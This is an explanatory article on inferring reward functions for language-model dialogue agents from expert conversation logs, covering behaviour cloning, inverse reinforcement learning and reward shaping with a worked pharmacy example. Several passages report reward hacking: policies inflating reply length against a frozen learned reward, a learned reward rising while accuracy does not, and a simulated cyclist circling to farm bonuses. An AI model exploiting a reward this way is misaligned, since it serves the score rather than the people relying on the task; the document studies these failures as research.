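# Inferring reward from recorded expert conversations and their later outcomes

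## What a recorded expert conversation contains and what it leaves out

Reward inference from expert conversations is a line of work in machine learning that uses records of what skilled people said to their clients, and what followed, to estimate how good each remark was. Pharmacists, counsellors, tutors and sales staff produce such records every day. A developer who wants a language model to do similar work could train it to copy the transcripts, or could use reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical score called the reward. Transcripts don't include that score, so someone has to supply it or an algorithm has to infer it.

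A man writes to an online pharmacy that he is 35 and has had a cold for two days. The pharmacist asks whether he has a fever, and he says yes. She asks for his temperature, which is 38.5 °C, and then about a cough, which is dry. She recommends a medicine, and the pharmacy's system records a purchase. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training language models from pharmacists' conversations, uses the same client and three questions as an illustration, but the temperature, the dry cough and the purchase are invented here. A log, or trajectory, is the record of one such conversation as an ordered list of turns by the expert and the client.

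### The conversation as a sequence of decisions

*A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) showed that the formal language of sequential decisions fits any dialogue system. The usual form is the Markov decision process, which has a handful of parts. The state is the conversation so far. The action is the expert's next utterance. The transition is the client's reply, which joins the history and so produces the next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next utterance in each state, and the pharmacist's habits amount to one. The reward is a number attached to a single turn. Adding up the rewards from some turn onwards gives the return:

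Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, notes that it also encourages short dialogues, and that it can represent a probability of 1 − γ that the user hangs up at each turn.

| State before the turn | Action | Transition | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 35, cold for two days | Ask about fever | Fever: yes | Not in the log |
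| The same, plus fever | Ask for the temperature | 38.5 °C | Not in the log |
| The same, plus 38.5 °C | Ask about a cough | Dry cough | Not in the log |
| The same, plus dry cough | Recommend a medicine | Conversation ends; purchase | Not in the log |

The Markov condition requires that the chance of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. A state that contains everything the system has observed meets this condition automatically, as *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2011) points out, but such a state was impractical for early systems. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011) describe NJFun, a telephone service for finding things to do in New Jersey, and call the full transcript an obvious but impractical choice of state. They estimated the probability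 of each transition by dividing the number of times the system took action a in state s and arrived in s′ by the number of times it took a in s. Whole transcripts almost never repeat, so counts over them would be useless, and the team reduced each dialogue to a few features.

Language models take the text of the conversation history as input, and recent work has gone back to using the full transcript as the state. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) and *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) both do this. A model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an action can be defined as a single token or as the whole reply. *ATPO* (2026), a method for medical dialogue, treats the whole reply as the action and the tokens as smaller actions within it. Scoring a turn means scoring the whole reply, so the pharmacist's question counts as one action.

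Even a complete conversation history leaves out much of what influences the client. In *Unlocking Proactivity*, each simulated user has a profile that governs every reply and the final decision to accept or reject, and the agent never sees it. Real clients also have a budget, a level of worry and a supply of medicine at home, which the conversation may not mention. If such a fact affects both what the expert says and how the conversation ends, it confounds any estimate of how the expert's words affected the ending.

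### What the log holds and what it lacks

Alibaba Group's public dataset *RealMedConv* gives an idea of what real logs look like. It contains 2,000 conversations between licensed pharmacists and people seeking over-the-counter medicines for 20 common conditions, machine-translated from Chinese and mostly three to five turns long. Each entry has a session number, a broad diagnostic category and the alternating messages, with a marker where the pharmacist would look up a medicine. The publisher withheld the drug names, and there is no field for purchases, although Wei and colleagues, who work at the same company, report purchases as a business measure for the live service they built. Such outcomes may well be stored in separate sales records, which someone has to join to the transcripts before anyone can learn from them.

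The most obvious omission from an expert log is the reward. Textbook accounts of dialogue as a decision process, such as *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), represent a trajectory as a repeating sequence of state, action and reward, but an expert log contains only the states and actions.

Logs also contain no replies to questions the pharmacist never asked, which are called counterfactual responses. If she had asked about allergies first, the man might have mentioned a reaction to aspirin, or he might have lost patience and left. Singh and colleagues faced the same problem with NJFun. The value of an action in a given state is unknown until someone tries it there, so they had the training version pick at random among sensible options until it had tried each many times, which a pharmacist with a feverish client does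 not do.

More logs of the same kind are of limited help. Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, observe that a stored corpus cannot show how a dialogue would have ended under a different policy, because that policy would have led to different replies. They tested their policies on simulated users instead, which required them to trust the simulation.

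The transcript also leaves out the pharmacist's reasons for asking a question. She may have asked about fever to rule out influenza, to choose between two medicines, or because it was on a checklist, and the transcript would read the same in each case. Wei and colleagues encountered a similar problem, because questions about pregnancy, allergies and past illness recur across consultations as part of standard procedure. The frequency of a question is therefore weak evidence that it mattered for a particular client.

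### Reward, return, outcome and aim

Discussions of learning from logs often confuse outcomes, rewards and returns. Suppose a four-turn conversation ends in a purchase. The purchase is an outcome, a recorded event that has no numerical value until someone assigns it one. If a designer gives 20 points to a last turn that ends in a purchase and −1 to every turn before it, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 20. The return from the first turn is then 17 without discounting, or about 11.9 with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9.

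So the question about fever has a reward of −1 for that turn alone and a return of 17. The return includes all later rewards, whether or not the question affected them.

The pharmacist has a different aim, which Alibaba Group's description of the dataset gives as gathering enough information about symptoms to make an appropriate recommendation. A pharmacist who sends a client with alarming symptoms to a doctor meets that goal without making a sale. The designer's numbers can also conflict with that goal. If the man would have bought the medicine anyway, skipping all three questions raises the return from 17 to 20.

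Even when the outcome of a conversation is clear, researchers must choose how to turn it into a reward. NJFun asked callers at the end to say "good", "so-so" or "bad", and the researchers also knew whether each caller had completed the task. They chose to optimise task completion, but a team that cared more about callers' opinions could have used those answers as the reward and trained a different system from the same calls.

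### Copying the expert

Behaviour cloning uses the logs without any reward. It trains a model to reproduce the expert's next utterance, and for language models it is the same as supervised fine-tuning. The example yields four training pairs, one for each row of the table. The first pairs the opening message with the question about fever, the second pairs the opening message plus "fever: yes" with the question about temperature, and so on. Training raises the sum of log π(aₜ | sₜ) over all such pairs, which makes the pharmacist's actual words more probable given what preceded them.

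Wei and colleagues use a graph to explain the weakness of learning from one recorded order of questions. Each node is a piece of information that bears on the recommendation, and a consultation is a path that has to visit enough of them. If the patient has a fever, the pharmacist would naturally ask for their temperature next, but cough is on a separate branch. She could instead ask about cough first, then fever, then temperature, and learn the same information. A model that has seen only the first order learns to ask about fever after a patient reports a cold, but its training data doesn't show that cough is an equally good place to start.

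A large collection will contain both orders, and a model cloned from it will learn both, but only in proportion to how often experts use them. If nine pharmacists in ten open with fever, a faithful copy opens with fever nine times in ten. That 0.9 measures habit, and it would be the same whether cough was a slightly worse opening, an equally good one, or a better one that few pharmacists had been taught. A question that nobody in the logs asked gets a probability near zero, however useful it might be. Wei and colleagues give the example of a human expert who leaves out a safety question, such as one about allergies, which the clone then leaves out too.

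Their experiment suggests that the problem is real. They trained a model with seven billion parameters to imitate 1,600 of the pharmacist dialogues, a method called cloning. A second language model then scored its questions from 0 to 1 against what the pharmacist went on to find out. The average score fell from 0.50 before training to 0.40 after, though the model got much better at knowing when to stop asking, rising from 16 to 74 per cent correct. The paper's own method optimises the question score, so the score is a poor way to compare that method with cloning. It is fairer for comparing the model before and after cloning, since neither version had trained on it.

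Casanueva and colleagues add two older complaints about copying a corpus. The people in it may not have behaved optimally, and copying ignores how an utterance affects the rest of the dialogue. Judging whether one question is better than another, or just as good, requires some measure of worth besides frequency.

### Where a reward can come from

A designer can write the reward, people can supply it as labels, or an algorithm can infer it from the log.

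For years the first was the normal practice in dialogue systems. *Adaptive Dialog Policy Learning with Hindsight and User Modeling* (2020) describes its plainest form as a big bonus for success, a big penalty for failure and a small penalty for every turn. Kwan and colleagues found that most of the work they surveyed used this convention. The pharmacist scheme above is a variant. This kind of reward suits a caller who knows which train ticket they want, since the quickest successful call is more or less the best.

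Paek complained in 2006 that the reward "is almost always set by intuition, not data". The finished system's behaviour is very sensitive to the reward values, but a developer has little to go on in choosing them. In Paek's example of an airline's booking line, a caller who turns out to be comparing holiday prices may be glad of a long conversation, and a fixed penalty per turn works against that caller. The rewards also don't distinguish a shrewd question from a pointless one until the conversation ends, because every question in the pharmacist's log carries the same one-point penalty.

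Tutoring shows the limits of the convention more clearly. Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara (2014), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Conversational Agents in a Virtual Environment*, argue that a reward for finishing quickly may be wrong for learners, who often do not know how to do the task. One could reward what the student learns instead, but they remark that even tutors usually find it difficult to write down a formula for good tutoring. The best argument for inferring a reward from expert conversations is that experts can often do things they cannot specify.

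Asking people for scores avoids the need for a reward formula. In *Findings from Experiments of On-line Joint Reinforcement Learning of Semantic Parser* (2021), users rated each reply on a five-step scale from −1 to 1, and the system combined the ratings with 20 points for success and a penalty of one point per turn. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, asked experts for one score per dialogue and used an algorithm to divide it among the states. This is less work for the raters, but they don't judge how much each state contributed. With language models, the usual label is a preference between two answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that annotators are noisy and expensive, and that showing them the data may breach privacy. Privacy is a serious concern for anyone holding medical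 or counselling transcripts.

Inferring the reward uses only records the organisation already has. Paek suggested research into systems that would watch people converse and infer the reward from what they did. Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara later tried this on 1,250 stored dialogues in which seven people played the helpful characters in an educational game.

Three terms cover most of the methods. Offline reinforcement learning (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) uses a fixed dataset, without new interaction, to learn a policy that maximises return, with the reward given in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the expert's observed behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. Hindsight relabelling gives a past turn or conversation a new goal, action or score based on what happened later. Learn-to-Ask, the method of Wei and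 colleagues, adapts it to score each question by what the expert went on to find out. In the pharmacist's log, the evidence for inverse reinforcement learning is her choice to ask about fever when she could have asked something else. Hindsight relabelling uses the observed future, the part of the log after that question, which records a temperature of 38.5 and a dry cough.

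## Inverse reinforcement learning: the reward that would explain the expert's choices

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the pharmacist's questions to a reward that would make them the right ones to ask. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000. Given the expert's behaviour and a description of how each action changes the state, the task is to find a reward under which no other policy earns a higher return. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, write the objective as

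max over r, min over π: J(πᴱ, r) − J(π, r)

Here J(π, r) is the expected return of policy π under reward r, and πᴱ is the expert's policy. For each candidate reward, the inner minimum compares the expert's policy with the policy that has the highest expected return. The expert's own policy is among the options, so the difference is never above zero, and it is zero only when no other policy does better. A reward that favours short conversations fails this test on the pharmacist's logs, because recommending a medicine at once would give a higher return than her policy. Many rewards pass, including one that is zero everywhere.

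In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng made the problem easier by adding the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. In a pharmacy the features might be the number of symptoms the pharmacist has learned about and the number of questions she has repeated. If her conversations average three symptoms and 0.1 repeats, any policy with the same averages gets the same return as she does, whatever the weights are. A learner can therefore match her return without knowing the weights.

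Both versions assume the expert is optimal, which fits real logs badly. Suppose an expert asks clients with a two-day cold about fever 70 per cent of the time, cough 20 per cent and allergies 10 per cent. An optimal expert would mix the three questions only if they were exactly equally good, so the strict version makes no use of the difference between 70 and 10 per cent.

### Better conversations are likelier

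Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a softer assumption in 2008, under the name maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The expert usually chooses well but not always, and the probability of a whole conversation τ grows exponentially with its return R(τ):

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

The constant Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible conversations, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Two conversations with equal returns are equally likely, and a conversation whose return is one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. The name comes from the fact that, among all distributions that reproduce the expert's average features, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it assumes the least about everything else. (The same formula can be turned round to infer which goal a past conversation served, an idea that hindsight relabelling uses.)

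The algorithm then fits the reward by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the recorded conversations as probable as possible. This means maximizing the average of R(τ) over the logs minus log Z. The first term pushes up the reward of what the experts did, while the second pushes down the reward of conversations that are probable under the current model. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each weight moves in proportion to the difference between the feature's average in the expert's conversations and its average under the model. For example, if the pharmacist learns three symptoms per conversation and the model predicts two, the weight on symptoms rises. Fitting stops when the averages agree, which is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition again.

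Conversations raise two difficulties. First, Z is a sum over every possible conversation, which nobody can compute. Later work estimates it from a sample, weighting each conversation by exp(R) divided by the probability of drawing it, as Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke explain in *Dialogue Generation* (2018). Second, the expert controls only half of a conversation, but the formula, taken literally, makes a high-return conversation likelier even when the return came from a lucky reply by the client. Ziebart, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey corrected this in 2010 with a causal version, in which the expert's choice at each turn depends only on what the client has said so far.

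### What a 70/20/10 split implies

In the causal version, the probability of an action depends on its value Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and carrying on in the same manner afterwards:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

This is the softmax function. The sum runs over all available actions, and its logarithm is the value of the state, V(s), so log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Subtracting this equation for one action from that for another in the same state cancels V(s), so the difference in their Q values is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Q is higher for fever than for cough by ln(0.7/0.2) = ln 3.5 = 1.25, and higher than for allergies by ln(0.7/0.1) = ln 7 = 1.95.

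The unit is arbitrary because it depends on the softmax temperature, which sets how reliably the expert picks the better option. The calculation fixes the temperature at one. At a temperature of two, the same percentages would give gaps of 2.51 and 3.89. The percentages would also be the same whether each pharmacist varies her opening or seven in ten of them always ask about fever, and the model fits the same difference in reward in both cases.

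It is tempting to call 1.25 the extra reward for asking about fever. In a conversation that continues, however, the value of a question has two parts:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

The first part is the reward for the turn itself. The second is the discounted value of the next state s′, averaged over the client's possible replies. If every question loses one point, as in the hand-written scheme for the pharmacist, and there is no discounting, the immediate rewards are equal and the whole gap of 1.25 comes from the better position she is in after an answer about fever. But the same percentages would appear if the fever question itself earned 1.25 points more than the other question and both led to equally good positions, or if it earned one point less and led to a position 2.25 points better.

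To separate a question's immediate reward from the value of the turns that follow, an algorithm has to work backwards from later turns. It also needs an estimate of how clients reply to each question, including those the pharmacist seldom asks. A difference in value equals a difference in reward only at the last turn, because no turns follow it.

So far, the inferred values are only the frequencies in another form. A reward with a free parameter for every state and question can reproduce any set of habits, so it would add little to behaviour cloning. A reward is more useful when it has fewer free parameters than the policy it explains. If two weights, one on new symptoms and one on repeated questions, account for thousands of choices, they can also rank questions in situations missing from the logs.

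### Using a classifier as the reward

Adversarial methods avoid computing Z. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known one, generative adversarial imitation learning, in 2016. It starts with a policy, often a cloned one, which produces its own turns. A second model, the discriminator, trains on a mixture of these and the expert's turns to estimate the probability D that a given turn came from the expert. The algorithm converts D into a reward, for example log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for turns that look like the expert's. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy to increase this reward. The updated policy produces new turns, and the cycle repeats.

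Suppose that in the pharmacist's opening, the policy begins by asking the three questions equally often, and the discriminator receives equal numbers of turns from the policy and the expert. The discriminator's best output for each question is then the expert's share divided by the sum of the expert's and the policy's shares.

| Question | Expert | Policy | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 70% | 33% | 0.68 | 0.74 |
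| Cough | 20% | 33% | 0.38 | −0.51 |
| Allergies | 10% | 33% | 0.23 | −1.20 |

The gaps between the rewards are again 1.25 and, allowing for rounding, 1.95, but they hold only for this policy. If reinforcement learning pushes the fever question to 90 per cent, D falls to 0.44 at the next refit and the reward for fever becomes negative, so the policy asks about it less often. Without the refit, the policy would end up asking about fever every time. Once the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero for every question, so the reward can't be reused elsewhere.

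Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine addressed this last problem in 2018 with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They fixed the form of the discriminator as D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where π is the policy's own probability for the turn and f is a learned score. When the policy matches the expert, D can equal 0.5 only if exp(f) equals the expert's probability. The score for fever therefore settles at ln 0.7 instead of vanishing, and the gaps between scores remain. They also split f into a reward for the turn and a term for the change in the state's value, to separate immediate from long-run worth.

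### Learned rewards in dialogue systems

*Learning the Reward Model of Dialogue POMDPs* (Boularias, Chinaei and Chaib-Draa, 2010) was an early application of inverse reinforcement learning to dialogue. A POMDP is a decision process in which the system cannot observe the state directly and has to estimate it, as when it guesses a user's intention from speech. In *Dialogue Strategy Learning in Healthcare*, Chinaei and Chaib-draa (2014) later learned the users' intentions, a model of the user and the reward from healthcare dialogues. The 2010 study used linear programming, as did Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara's work on an educational game, and later researchers judged that neither would scale to real applications.

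Neural networks removed the limit on size, and *Dialogue Generation* trained one on about 157,000 three-turn exchanges to write replies in the style of film scripts. Its reward model scored every word of a reply given the two preceding turns. The generator produced new replies throughout training, but each exchange ended there, so nobody answered them. Human judges preferred the result to an earlier adversarial system in 47 per cent of comparisons and preferred the earlier system in 28 per cent. Much of that gain came from an entropy term that kept the generator from repeating itself. Against a version with the same term but an ordinary discriminator, the lead shrank to 36 per cent against 27. Judges still rated 59 per cent of the best system's replies as unusable.

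Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019) applied the method to whole conversations in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*. They used MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,483 dialogues about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services. Their system chose dialogue acts, such as telling the user that a restaurant serves Italian food, but not their wording. In each round, the policy talked to a simulated user. The reward estimator then raised its score f for the acts in human dialogues and lowered it for the policy's acts. The reward for each turn was f minus the log-probability that the policy had given to the act.

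With the learned reward, the system completed 86.5 per cent of tasks with a rule-based simulated user. The same learning algorithm completed 59.1 per cent with a hand-written reward of 80 points for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn, even though that reward had access to the user's true goal. Most of the improvement came from what the estimator had learned, and some came from giving the reward at each turn. When the team gave the sum of the learned rewards only at the end of the dialogue, success fell to 76.4 per cent. The estimator was trained without success labels, but the 865 successful test dialogues had an average return of 11.2, compared with −71.6 for the 135 that failed.

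The human dialogues scored only 75 per cent on the same measure, but this is weak evidence that the system did better than people. The people playing users probably forgot to ask for some of the information on their list, which the measure counts as failure.

A more serious doubt is that the benefit of a learned reward seems to depend heavily on which simulator answers the policy's questions during training. When Takanobu and colleagues replaced the simulator's rules with a neural network that imitated users, success with the learned reward fell to 19.7 per cent, barely above the 18.3 per cent with the hand-written reward. They blame the network, which often gave unreasonable replies, but a team with pharmacy logs would face the same choice of simulators.

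Hou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Imperfect also Deserves Reward*, objected to alternating between training the discriminator and the policy. Each trains against the other while the other is changing, which makes it hard to tell whether either is improving. They instead trained the discriminator offline, against artificial state-action pairs that a generator produced from random noise, and then kept it fixed. It scores the domain, the type of act and the detail in turn, so an act in the wrong domain gets little reward for correct detail. Training the reward model requires no simulated user, but the policy still trains with one. The policy's reward is the learned reward plus a conventional reward for success. Keeping the reward fixed also has a drawback, which became clear in later work on language models.

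### The reward inside a cloned model

Since 2025 most of this research has moved to language models and to single answers, where the policy can train without a client. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning, is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning, a method that Divyansh Garg and colleagues published in 2021. A model trained to copy experts has therefore also learned a reward that explains their choices.

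The proof takes a few lines. A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Treat the scores as values Q, and log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), as in the pharmacist's case. Inverse soft Q-learning searches over values instead of rewards, because each set of values implies a reward. With no discounting, and with a next state that is simply the text so far plus the chosen token, that reward is

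r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

The method looks for the values that maximise the total of these rewards along the expert's answers, minus the value of the starting state. Adding and subtracting V(s) in each term turns it into log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′). The value subtracted at one token is added back at the next, so all the values cancel except that of the starting state, which the objective subtracts, and that of the finished text, which is zero. This leaves the sum of log π(a | s) over the expert's tokens, which is what supervised fine-tuning maximises.

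The equivalence requires undiscounted returns and no extra penalty on the reward. The proof also covers only text that the model writes alone. In a conversation, the client writes part of the next state, so recovering the reward for a turn would require averaging V(s′) over all the replies the client might have given. The log contains only the reply the client did give.

Rearranging the identity gives a token's log-probability as its reward plus the change in state value from before the token to after it. Adding such a change to a reward is called potential-based shaping. The changes cancel over a whole answer, so the best policy stays the same. A cloned model's log-probabilities can therefore serve as a reward for each token, even though they mix immediate and long-run worth. For the pharmacist's three openings, treated as single actions, the log-probabilities are ln 0.7, ln 0.2 and ln 0.1,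 or −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. The first exceeds the other two by 1.25 and 1.95, as before.

Training a cloned model on the reward it already contains does not improve it under the full maximum-entropy formulation, which also rewards the policy for staying varied, because the best policy for this reward is the cloned model itself. Without the bonus for variety, the policy moves towards the expert's most common choices and would end up asking about fever every time. That is an improvement only if the most common choice is the better one.

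Li and colleagues also subtract from each token's reward the log-probability that the same model gave the token halfway through fine-tuning. They do this because log-probabilities are never positive, so extra tokens can only lower the total, which favours short answers. The reward then measures how much the second half of training raised or lowered the token's probability. If the half-trained model gave fever, cough and allergies probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the rewards would be 0.34, −0.41 and −0.69. The order is the same, but the gaps are no longer 1.25 and 1.95, so the reward that works in practice is not exactly the one in the theorem.

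They fine-tuned four models of four to eight billion parameters on 100,000 question-answer pairs, many of them written by other language models, and then trained each model further on its dense reward. GPT-4o compared the further-trained models' answers with those of the fine-tuned versions. The further-trained models won 55 to 67 per cent of the comparisons on three test sets. Without the halfway correction they won 40 to 51 per cent, so the correction accounts for all of the gain. Giving the reward token by token instead of at the end added 11 to 14 points for Mistral but less than six for the others.

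Extracting the reward from a fine-tuned model requires no new samples, because the original and fine-tuned versions can both score existing text. This makes the method attractive for anyone who has only logs, although the later reinforcement learning does need new answers from the policy.

### When the learned reward rises and accuracy does not

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the adversarial method to written reasoning. Their system, R-AIRL, learns from worked solutions to school mathematics problems, medical questions and a broad set of science questions. A discriminator that compares the expert's solutions with the policy's can succeed by recognising style alone. R-AIRL therefore labels the policy's solutions as good if their final answers agree with the expert's and bad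 if they don't. It also adds copies of the expert's solutions with deliberately inserted errors to the bad examples. The discriminator then has to distinguish good examples from bad ones written in the same style.

The discriminator can score a solution once at the end, every 15 tokens, or at every token. In each round of training, the policy first generates new solutions, each of which is a single answer.

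With one score at the end, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. The three gains in mathematics were convincing, at about 14 to 16 percentage points. The other four were below two points, less than the margin of error. With the Llama 3.1 model, R-AIRL did worse than fine-tuning on both the medical and the science questions.

Scoring every token often failed, although in principle it should teach more than one score per solution because it shows where a solution went wrong. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8 per cent with one score per solution, 70.1 per cent with fine-tuning, and 38.4 per cent with a score on every token. In some runs on the science questions, the policy's learned reward kept rising and the discriminator distinguished good solutions from bad less reliably, but there was no lasting rise in the share of correct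 answers. Fanconi and colleagues call this reward-task decoupling. They attribute it to the many small mistakes a discriminator makes when it judges single tokens, which reinforcement learning then amplifies.

Fanconi and colleagues could detect the decoupling only because the test questions have answer keys. Successful training also produces a rising reward and a discriminator that can't distinguish the model's output from the expert's. A team that trained on counselling transcripts would have both curves but no answer key to check them against.

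The same reward worked better for selecting finished answers than for training. When each model wrote 16 solutions and the reward was used to choose among them, accuracy was higher than with a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17 points, was for the mathematics model that token-level training had damaged, but its accuracy was still well below that of fine-tuning. Selection puts less optimization pressure on a flawed reward than training does, because the policy doesn't change to exploit it.

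### Rewards that a person can read

A neural discriminator's scores come without an explanation, so a developer learns about a flaw only from its effects. PARED, the method introduced in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, July 2026), limits the reward to eight features of a reply. Another language model rates the reply for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other features are its length and the share of text devoted to each of several topics. A logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products estimates the probability D that a reply came from the expert, and log D is the reward. The regression has 44 coefficients and a constant, which a person can read.

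The "humans" in the title were language models. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 replies for the main experiment, half for adult readers and half for children, and each audience had its own reward. The prompts include conversations in progress, but PARED scores one reply at a time, and training uses new replies from the policy. A judge model then compared each trained model with the original three-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on the 4,000 replies won 79.0 per cent of decided comparisons, fine-tuning followed by PARED won 85.8 per cent, and PARED without fine-tuning won 72.1 per cent. PARED therefore worked better as a supplement to fine-tuning than as a replacement for it.

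A simpler method skips the inference and maximises the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. After fine-tuning, this lowered the win rate to 73.8 per cent, which suggests that the experts' balance between the features held information that the ratings lacked. The result reversed on a second model, Gemma 3, where the plain average reached 75.9 per cent and PARED 61.8.

The readable coefficients helped explain a failure in one experiment, where Wiliński and colleagues fitted the reward once and froze it. The fine-tuned model's replies grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, while the expert's averaged 532. The coefficients showed that the reward rose with length for both audiences. Length had helped to tell the expert's replies from the first batch of the policy's, but the frozen reward set no limit on it. By the end, the reward almost always ranked the policy's replies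 above the expert's. Refitting the reward during training kept replies near 650 tokens, and the win rate was 85.8 per cent, against 58.1 per cent with the frozen reward.

A fixed reward avoids the moving target that Hou and colleagues complain about, which makes it easier to train against, but it is also easier to exploit. Whether the reward was frozen or refitted mattered much less when the researchers removed length from the features, with the frozen reward reaching 83.7 per cent and the refitted one 84.6. A team that cannot keep sampling from its policy, because each sample would need a client to talk to, should therefore take particular care over which features the policy can inflate.

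GRACE makes the reward still more readable by expressing it as a short Python program, which it finds by evolutionary search. A language model looks at examples of expert and non-expert behaviour and writes several candidate programs. A fitness score from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning measures how well each program gives high values to the expert's states and low values to the rest. The language model then revises the better programs, using the states they scored wrongly, and the best programs go on to the next round.

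Sapora and colleagues tested it on mazes, simulated robots and a phone's clock app, but not on conversations. In the mazes, eight expert examples per task were enough to produce a reward that trained one agent to succeed 92 per cent of the time across the tasks, compared with 95 per cent for an agent trained on the true reward. A standard adversarial method with 2,000 examples per task reached 31 per cent. Only the robots needed fresh samples from the learner to improve the reward. The bad examples came from random behaviour for the mazes and from people using other apps for the clock app.

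The method did worst on the most complex robot, a simulated humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the language model could not interpret long lists of numbers well. They also doubt that code suits raw inputs such as images. A transcript is text, which language models process well, but a program still needs a way to recognise that "any temperature?" and "do you feel hot?" are the same question. A pharmacy version might award a point each time a new symptom is raised and call a grader, a language model that scores utterances, to decide what counts as a new symptom. The program would remain readable, but the grader would make part of the judgement.

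### The ending is not needed

None of these methods needs to know how a conversation ended to infer a reward, though two come close to using that information. R-AIRL checks whether the policy's final answer agrees with the expert's, but that answer is part of the expert's text, not a later event. In its maze experiments, GRACE treats only the last state of each expert run as a good example. This works because those runs stop when the task is done, but it may not work for consultations, which can also stop because the client gives up.

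This makes inverse reinforcement learning suitable for collections such as *RealMedConv*, which have no record of what clients bought or whether they recovered. However, the method does not use such records even when they exist. If two pharmacists ask the same questions and hear the same answers, their questions receive the same reward, even if one client recovers and the other ends up in hospital.

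## Why behaviour alone does not fix the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning always produces a reward, but many other rewards may fit the same logs equally well. Some of this ambiguity would remain even if the pharmacist never made a mistake. The ambiguity is greater if she can make mistakes, since she may have left out a question because she considers it unimportant or because she forgot it.

### Different rewards, identical logs

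Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the same is true of potential-based shaping, the kind of change that separates a cloned model's log-probabilities from its reward. In its general form, each state s has a number Φ(s), its potential, and the reward for a turn changes by the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the present one:

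r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potentials can be anything, as long as they are zero once the conversation has ended.

Suppose the hand-written scheme for the pharmacist, without discounting, is given a potential of 5 points for every fact she has learned since the opening message. Each question now earns 4 points instead of −1, because it raises the potential by 5. The recommendation earns 5 instead of 20, because 15 points of potential disappear when the conversation ends. With a potential of −5 per fact, each question earns −6 and the recommendation earns 35.

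| Turn | Original reward | Potential of 5 per fact | Potential of −5 per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about fever | −1 | 4 | −6 |
| Ask for the temperature | −1 | 4 | −6 |
| Ask about a cough | −1 | 4 | −6 |
| Recommend; purchase | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Return | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Suppose clients who get a recommendation without being asked any questions buy the product half the time, and a failed sale earns nothing. Skipping the questions then has an expected return of 10 under all three rewards. A rational pharmacist would ask her three questions under each reward, so her logs would be identical.

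Klassen (2016) sets out the proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Klassen also gives an example of a bonus that is not a difference of potentials. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. With a flat bonus of 5 points per question, the pharmacist could similarly collect points forever by never making a recommendation. Potential shaping avoids this because it subtracts the points on the last turn.

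The same example shows that adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. If conversations last the same number of turns under every policy, or never end, the constant raises all returns equally. But real conversations vary in length, and adding 2 points per turn would turn the penalty of 1 for each question into a reward of 1.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplication by a positive number can alter the optimal policy in some environment.

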